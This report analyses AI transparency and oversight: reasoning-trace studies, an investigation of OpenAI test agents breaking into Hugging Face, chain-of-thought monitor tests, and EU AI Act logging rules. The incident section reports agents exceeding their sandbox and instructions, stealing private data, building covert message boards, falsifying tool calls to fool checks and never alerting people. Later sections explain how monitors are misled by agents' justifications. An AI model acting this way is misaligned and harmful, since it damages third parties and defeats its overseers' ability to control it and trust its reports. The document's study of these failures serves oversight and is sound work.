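The 13 interviews show that builders at one company mean different things by the same word, but they are too few to show how common each meaning is. Even if the sample were random and three of the 13 held a view, the share among all builders could be from about 5% to 54%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers recruited people through internal developer communities, emails and personal referrals.

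Some views may also be missing. If 10% of builders held a view, a random sample of 13 would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of them. Builders at a small firm or a hospital might have raised concerns that nobody at this company did. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the company's resources may make it unusual, and that they collected perceptions and did not measure how transparent any system was. The builders' comments about end users are opinions about what other people need. Together with the trial, they are a good reason to test whether summaries are enough.

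### A clutch in a toy truck

In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) at Intel Labs examined what the reasoning in a multi-agent system contained. The system was an assistant meant to guide factory technicians through manual work, and the researchers tested it on assembling toy vehicles as a stand-in for that work. One agent planned the steps, others searched the instructions and wrote the answer, and another checked it for safety.

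A user asked what the toy truck's "dump box" was connected to. The model's reasoning began with the guide to taking the toy apart, then turned to what a dump box typically is "in mechanical terms". It concluded that the part belonged to the transmission and answered that it was connected to the motor and the clutch. The toy has no clutch or transmission, and the instructions mention neither. In another case, the system claimed that it could communicate only in English and gave a reason, but it responded sensibly when the researchers wrote to it in German.

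In their account of the work, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems*, Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike call such texts "explanations without explainability". They compare the pipeline to the children's game of telephone, in which a message becomes distorted as players whisper it from one to the next. Making every agent explain itself can add to the confusion rather than reveal where the distortion began, because the explanations come from the same models as the errors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue more generally that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model.

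To see how common the problem was, the Intel researchers had experts and GPT-4o score the answers and the reasoning. The two scores were only weakly related, so bad reasoning was a weak sign of a bad answer. Much of the reasoning was incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong. Models trained to write out their reasoning also gave worse answers than the ordinary models they were compared with.

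These results come from models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each reasoning model also differed from its ordinary counterpart in its training, so the comparison can't show that writing out the reasoning caused the worse answers. Agreement between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' was modest, at 0.28 for questions about the toys and 0.48 for the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No technicians used the system in this test, so the claim that the reasoning doesn't help end users is based on the researchers' own reading of it.

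The researchers' reading of the reasoning suggests why the same text can be useful to a developer and useless to a technician. They could see the model drift from the toy to real machinery, which suggested two possible causes. The model might have focused on what is most familiar about dump trucks, or the agent that retrieves the instructions might have had trouble filling the model's context, so the system used general knowledge about real trucks instead. A developer could test both explanations. A technician who knew the toy would have rejected the answer without reading the reasoning, while one who didn't would have found several more sentences about clutches and gears, all consistent with the mistake.

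Watkins and colleagues expect people who discover misleading reasoning to lose trust in the system, perhaps permanently. In the LSAT trial, trust was higher among people who saw reasoning, even though half the answers were wrong. Both can be true if readers rarely discover the errors. For the toy truck, a link to the relevant step in the assembly guide would have let the technician check the answer. If the system had found no such step, the absence of a link would have been a better warning than anything in the reasoning.

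## The Hugging Face break-in: reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

An investigator has more time than a technician to trace an error, such as a reference to a clutch that doesn't exist, and can compare the reasoning with other records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 run records that included raw chains of thought.

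### From a test to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI switches off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks for this test to measure what a model can do. It runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

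Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

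Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). From these, the company could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it.

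OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. The two companies could therefore identify the attacker by comparing their logs, without using the agents' reasoning.

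### Six days with the records

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators began with about 80 run records and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI then supplied about 200 more records and a full copy of the board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced the entries together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

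OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this missed, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

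For the third visit, OpenAI therefore used a simpler, broader search for any ExploitGym agent whose record mentioned the main board during the week of the attack. This brought the total to about 1,300 records. The investigators then traced 100 new randomly chosen messages and identified the likely source of 99. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from agents missing from the records could still be up to about 5%, so the investigators' estimate that the records covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of messages is plausible but not certain.

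They learned only on the third visit, from the larger collection, that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some large project, was an agent's name. An auditor who accepted the provider's first selection would have missed the falsified calls and misunderstood who was organizing the work.

#### What people read and what they left to a model

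Many of the records were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with passages from the run records. A model had picked out most of these passages, though some were random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers. The investigators also interviewed nine of those researchers.

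Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the remaining analysis. They searched the whole collection for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert someone, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Once, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem,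 partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it was analyzing. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by having another company's model repeat the most important searches, but OpenAI would then have had to share its raw reasoning outside the company or bring in a competitor's model.

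#### Missing evidence

Most run records lacked a small part of the agent's activity, usually because its sandbox had reset or the record ended early. The investigators estimate that they had just over 90% of the activity on the main board. The copy of that board didn't cover other channels the agents had used, including an earlier board and outside services.

The records did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, especially near the start or end of a record.

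They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. So if an agent wrote that it joined the attack because its task was impossible, they couldn't give the same model a solvable task to see whether it still joined.

The scope was also limited. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how it had handled the incident, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

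The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, citing intellectual property, and they paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that while negotiating the text they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

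### What the reasoning added

Greenblatt has said that lacking the agents' reasoning would have greatly hindered the work. One likely reason is that their messages were short strings of abbreviations. The first request for help on the main board, for example, ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The chain of thought of the agent that posted it shows what this meant. After hours of work, the agent had concluded that its task was impossible because nothing in the target program used the output of the faulty code.

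The table separates what the investigators could learn from actions and messages from what they learned by reading the reasoning as well.

| Question | Actions and messages | Chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked Hugging Face? | Matching credentials and a server name pointed to OpenAI's agents | Not needed |
| How did the agents organize themselves? | They assigned tasks, shared results and vetoed one another's plans | Explained what many of the messages meant |
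| Why did they attack? | They looked for private datasets and information about the test | Most hoped to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they know it was off limits? | Their instructions allowed only the specified flaw in the assigned target | Many recognized this and carried on |
| Whom did they try to deceive? | They falsified tool calls and gave misleading descriptions | Mostly automated checks, rarely people |
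| Did they think of telling a person? | None did | Between three and six considered it |

The messages alone showed a good deal about how the agents organized themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others posted warnings to leave shared resources alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents adopted digital signatures and signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July.

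The messages were less informative about why agents complied. In one exchange, agents pressed another, which had plenty of its budget left, to end its run early for an experiment that might help the group. The board shows the pressure ("SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW"), and the agent's chain of thought shows that it agreed partly because it believed its chance of passing was already close to zero.

#### Scorer or answers?

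Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. In July, the usual explanation was instead that the agents had been looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test.

Their explanation is that the agents were wrong about how they would be scored. According to Greenblatt's separate summary (2026), the agents had a universal way to cheat at ExploitGym within four hours. Since they could already produce the flags, stealing answers would have gained them little. But they believed that the scorer would read their run records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Although OpenAI had not set up such a check, the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and some attacked another company in the hope of learning more about it.

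This makes sense of behaviour that would otherwise look pointless, and agents mentioned the supposed check both on the board and in their reasoning. The figures on individual motives are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 showed both. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

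The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. Another agent's record might contain a solution and also reveal how the scorer had judged it. Agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. There is good evidence that most agents in the sample hoped to learn about the scorer, but weaker evidence that they cared more about this than about the answers.

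#### Knowing and refusing

An action log can show that an agent exceeded its instructions, but usually not whether it had misunderstood them. In this case, the agents' reasoning often left little doubt that they had understood. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators based this finding on searches of only 10 to 30 records, so it is unclear how many of the 700 attackers recognized that they were exceeding their instructions.

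The reasoning also showed some agents holding back. One agent found the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out of it. In a log of actions, it would look much like an agent that had never noticed the attack. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and first asked the board for consent. An agent vetoed the idea because it considered the email a form of social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. These agents were willing to work from a hacked computer but objected to emailing a request for access, which suggests that their scruples were real but badly out of proportion.

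A chain of thought can be unfaithful, and future models may write less revealing ones. But there are some reasons to take these agents' reasoning seriously. They often wrote things that counted against them, which is more believable than a flattering explanation. They also seemed to assume that the scorer would look only at their actions and ignore their reasoning. A search found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer.

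In some places, the log of tool calls was less reliable than the agents' reasoning, even though software writes the log. Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the run records, about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, which the agents discussed openly in their reasoning. An auditor with only the log might have mistaken a false entry for a malfunction.

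In their August reports, OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log, or if the two reports describe different attempts.

### A channel outside the design

OpenAI has an official tool for messages between its agents, but these agents were supposed to work alone. A record of messages sent through that tool would have contained nothing about the attack. A customer's display of inter-agent messages, like those described earlier for Managed Agents, would also show nothing about such an attack if the agents left notes somewhere else.

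The improvised messages left traces in the run records because agents read and wrote them with ordinary tool calls. They were easy to find once someone knew where the board was, and the investigators obtained most of their records by searching for mentions of its location. That search would have missed an agent that used only a different channel. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through the software service, but the estimate excludes messages on other services.

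Someone searching for an unknown channel would have to look for any sign of communication, such as an agent reacting with surprise to news from another agent. Chains of thought are a good place to look for such signs. For example, one agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had such evidence for weeks. Agents had started leaving notes for one another during training in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. They recognized that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

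The agents' heavy use of the service brought it down on 4 July. The next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it, and took it offline. OpenAI replaced the service, tightened some controls and resumed the tests on 7 July. A new message board appeared the following day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not been aware of the earlier board or understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. No outsider has examined those decisions, since METR's investigation did not cover them.

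The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. It came from a security tool that detected unusual account activity, not from a monitor reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, but it had concentrated them on its employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research tests like this one.

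After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those runs, unauthorized communication was about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply. The reasoning already existed before the attack, but OpenAI had not analysed it for this purpose.

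OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing. It claims the new system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the system would raise among tens of thousands of ordinary runs.

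Alerting staff also helps only if they act on the alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have made more difference on 27 June than better monitoring, because the responders had already found the message board but the test kept running.

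## Automated monitors given the full reasoning

OpenAI's 30-minute rule takes effect only after an alert, and no team of people could read tens of thousands of runs to raise one. Companies therefore rely on monitors, which are models or programs that read run records and flag violations. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), developers typically have one frontier model watch another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. In a test by the institute that became public in November 2026, a monitor caught far fewer violations when it saw more of the record, the opposite of what one would expect.

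The test concerns monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because an agent can leave out half of what influenced its decision and still write enough for a monitor to catch its misbehaviour. An agent can also faithfully record a mistaken belief that it has permission to attack a server, and the monitor may then accept that belief. Monitorability depends partly on the monitor, so a record that is easy for one model to judge may be too hard for another.

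### Actions alone, then actions with reasoning

Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, read records from a security simulation in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of these records when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The simulation involved no real systems, and one model was watching another, so the result does not come from a multi-agent system.

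Out of 100 violating records, the monitor would catch 81 from the actions alone and 49 with the reasoning added. If the monitor judged the same records both times, the reasoning made it miss at least 32 violations it had caught before, and as many as 51 if the reasoning also exposed all 19 it had first missed. The reasoning may therefore have helped with some records while doing more harm with others.

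One cheap precaution would be for a company to run the monitor twice on every record, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises a flag. On these figures, this would miss at most 19 of the 100 violations, but the company would pay for two readings and have more false alarms to investigate.

According to Exame, the system card (safety document) that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra does not give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor got worse. The percentages imply at least 37 records (7 of 37 is 19%, and 19 of 37 is 51%), if the monitor judged the same records once in each condition and OpenAI rounded to whole percentages. With 37 records, the margin of error would put the 32-point difference between about 12 and 53 points, and with 100 records, between about 20 and 44. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in either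 case, unless most of the records came from a few nearly identical scenarios.

A more serious gap is that Exame does not report how often the monitor flags innocent records (false alarms). Suppose a company has 10,000 records, of which 100 contain violations, and its staff have time to review 148. The false-alarm rates in this table are invented.

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
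| Violations flagged | 81 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Innocent records flagged | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | 99 of 9,900 (1%) |
| Total flagged | 576 | 148 |
| Violations found in 148 reviews | about 21 | 49 |

Under these assumptions, staff would find more than twice as many violations with the monitor that reads the reasoning, even though it misses more of them. If both monitors had the same false-alarm rate, the action-only one would be better. The 51% figure is worrying, but a company would also need to know the false-alarm rates to choose between the two monitors.

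### What might have misled the monitor

One hypothesis is that the monitor accepted the agent's justification for its actions. The institute had already seen GPT-6 Astra justify simulated attacks on software outside the scope of a test, as it reported in September. The model often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes recognized that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

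It is unclear whether the November comparison used records from the same simulation, but reasoning of this kind could easily mislead a monitor. Suppose the instructions limit an agent to three local programs, and the log shows it uploading altered code to a fourth. A monitor that compares the upload with the list will detect a violation. If the monitor also reads the chain of thought, it will find the agent's account that it asked first, received a reply and considered the code harmless, all of which may be true. The monitor then has to decide whether the reply counted as permission, and it may reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent. The models that analysed the Hugging Face records similarly tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

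This is only one of several explanations that fit the two percentages, and researchers could test each of them.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The monitor accepts the agent's justifications | It misses fewer violations when researchers delete the justifications and keep the rest of the reasoning |
| The extra text distracts it from the actions | It misses just as many when researchers add irrelevant text of the same length |
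| The reasoning makes it less suspicious of every record | Its false alarms fall along with its catches |
| It shares blind spots with the agent | A monitor from another company misses fewer violations with the same reasoning |
| It excuses actions that the agent describes as simulated | It misses fewer when researchers delete remarks about being tested |

The last cause would make the result less relevant to ordinary use. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it studied from real use of Codex. If GPT-6 Astra wrote that its target looked simulated, the monitor may have classified the attack as harmless, with some justification. A monitor in a real company would presumably encounter such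 remarks less often.

Using several agents could make the problem of justifications worse. If a subagent decides that an upload is authorized and tells the lead agent, the lead agent may repeat this as fact in its own reasoning. A monitor reading both chains of thought would see the two agents agree, even though the lead agent had no evidence beyond the subagent's claim.

### When reasoning helps a monitor

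Exame contrasts the institute's result with research presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors missed when they saw only actions. Exame does not name the paper, but its description fits *Monitoring Monitorability*, published on OpenAI's site. That paper reports that monitors that could read the chain of thought outperformed action-only monitors in practical settings, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

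Its evaluations include three types of test. Intervention tests change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. Process tests concern how the agent reached its result. Outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result, such as whether the agent completed a secret second task alongside the one it was given.

The paper also reports that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. A weak monitor watching a strong agent improved when it used more computing power to make its judgement, and it improved faster if it could also see the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helped. In some cases a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get the same capability while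 making monitoring easier. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that the smaller model uses more computing power overall, so customers would pay extra for the readable reasoning.

The ICML paper and the institute's test differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. GPT-6.2 Astra, a strong monitor, caught 81% of the violations from the actions alone, so adding the reasoning could raise that rate relatively little but lower it a lot. A weaker monitor may need the reasoning to understand what the agent is attempting. The tasks also differed. When an agent attacks a system outside its scope, the log already shows the violation, and the reasoning may add mainly excuses. But a flaw that an agent deliberately leaves in a program may look like an honest mistake in the log, and the agent's written intention may be the best evidence that it wasn't.

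The agents were also different. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. The benefits reported in the ICML paper may therefore have shrunk with newer agents. Comparing false alarms can't settle this, because the paper scores monitors with its own metric and the institute's two figures count only missed violations.

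Brodsky (2026), in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Monitors most need the reasoning in these cases, because the actions reveal little. A company may therefore not be able to prevent such failures by having monitors ignore the reasoning when the actions clearly show a violation and consult it only in ambiguous cases.

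Some evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra itself is more encouraging. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed its system card on his blog thezvi, accepts that monitors reading both the actions and the reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, although he doubts that this will last. Overall, the evidence suggests that full reasoning often helps a monitor but can also make it worse, so a company should test monitors with and without it on its own agents. This is compatible with *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. It recommended investing in monitors that read reasoning and using them alongside other safety methods, since they miss some misbehaviour.

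#### Is the reasoning becoming less useful?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to assess how overseeing AI systems was likely to change. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor called the current state "pretty decent oversight". He thought that AI systems that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, for instance by reading their reasoning, but that several conditions that made this easy might not last.

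By December the institute was more worried. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased models and found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how developers build models. The researchers measured how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers acknowledge that neither ability directly measures monitorability. Still, a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning has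 less need to record its steps.

Some of these changes also make models more capable, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt them. Others might be worth making for safety reasons. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives the example of process supervision, in which a developer rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This may make the model safer, but it may also make its chain of thought less reliable for monitors, and the brief leaves open which effect should take priority.

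### OpenAI's limit on outside monitors

The institute also needs models to read long records. OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable, according to Exame. OpenAI probably wanted to keep the text from competitors who might use it for distillation.

What the institute calls correlated failures could make the evaluations less effective. Models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor may misjudge the same situations as the agent it is watching. If GPT-6 Astra mistakes an automated reply for permission, GPT-6.2 Astra may be more likely than an unrelated model to make the same mistake. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the November result, because the monitor belonged to the same family when it missed only 19%. They could explain the increase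 if related models differ little in how they judge arguments but more in how they judge actions.

Correlation also reduces the value of a second opinion. Let *m* be the share of violations that each of two monitors misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each monitor misses 19% of violations and their errors are independent (*r* = 0), about 4 violations in 100 get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 11 do. If the monitors always fail on the same records, 19 get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. Nobody has published the correlation for OpenAI's models, so these figures show only how much the combined miss rate could depend on it.

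The evaluations could also become harder to compare. Suppose an OpenAI monitor misses 35% of the violations by an OpenAI agent, and a different monitor misses 20% of those by another company's agent. The first agent may be harder to monitor, or its monitor may be worse. To find out, the institute would need to use the same monitor on both agents, but while the restriction applied, that monitor could not come from outside OpenAI. The restriction also prevented the institute from giving the same reasoning to an unrelated model, the most direct test of whether shared blind spots caused the 51% result.

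A reasonable compromise would be for the institute to run another developer's open-weight model on the institute's own computers. No competitor would receive the text, and OpenAI already trusts the institute to handle it. Such a monitor might be less capable than OpenAI's best model, but its mistakes would probably overlap less with the agent's. In Ma and colleagues' office workflows, DeepSeek V4 Pro was as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at finding the target failures.

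Auditors can answer some questions without seeing the secret material. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify companies' reports of the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is roughly the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. The evaluators would not have to see a model's architecture, because interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false claims could be enough. This approach would not work for the November test, because the evaluators there had to find out how a monitor responds to the exact text of the reasoning.

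Governments can limit an auditor's access too. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to the model at its release.

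## The EU's record-keeping rules and the cost of reading the records

The UK institute can examine a company's models only on terms that the company or a government accepts. The EU's AI Act will legally require record-keeping for certain uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. The Act doesn't specify whether those records must include the messages agents send one another. Storing these messages would cost very little, but having a model or a person read them would cost much more.

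### Who has to keep records

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III to the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

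The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. According to the definitions printed with *Article 12* in an online edition of the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A bank that builds its own loan system on OpenAI's models is therefore both provider and deployer of that system, and OpenAI is its supplier.

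Five articles matter most for run records. These are their main requirements as the EU adopted them in 2024:

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
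| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and can override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. None of the five articles gives a rejected loan applicant the right to read the logs.

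### The new dates

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, took effect six days before that date and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

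Commentary that gives August 2026 is therefore out of date. Vaughan's article on encrypted delegation gives both dates, August 2026 at the start and December 2027 further down.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties don't apply until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

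A bank that starts using a loan system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these logging duties. Replacing readable instructions between agents with encrypted ones might count as a significant change, because it affects what the bank can check. The bank could argue that the system still assesses loans in the same way.

### Is a message an event?

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The Act doesn't define an event. It requires systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

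- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, for example to people's fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 also sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

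On a narrow reading, an event is something that happens at a particular time, such as the arrival of an application, a tool call or a decision. The list of what biometric systems must log supports this reading, because it consists mostly of facts about such events. If the EU had wanted companies to log a system's intermediate text, it could have included that text in the list.

*Record-Keeping*, an unofficial engineering guide to the Act, is close to the narrow reading. It recommends an inference log, which stores information about each run of the model. Engineers can use the log to find inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, detect gradual changes and monitor the system. In a multi-agent system, however, the model runs many times for one application, and a subagent's input includes the lead agent's instruction. An inference log that stored the input of every run would therefore contain the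 messages between agents.

The broad reading starts from the three purposes. If an instruction is the only evidence that the system treated someone unfairly, a log that omits it doesn't help anyone identify the risk. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, faulty delegation or poor oversight. Its argument is about delegation between people and AI, but it applies reasonably well to delegation between agents.

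Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Vaughan maintains that it requires logs of inputs, outputs and decision points sufficient for "full traceability", which is a stronger and much more precise standard than the article's wording.

The broad reading is more convincing for inter-agent messages than for chains of thought. The system sends an instruction at a particular moment, and the instruction changes what another agent does next. It is harder to call a chain of thought an event, and Article 12 does not clearly require a company to store one.

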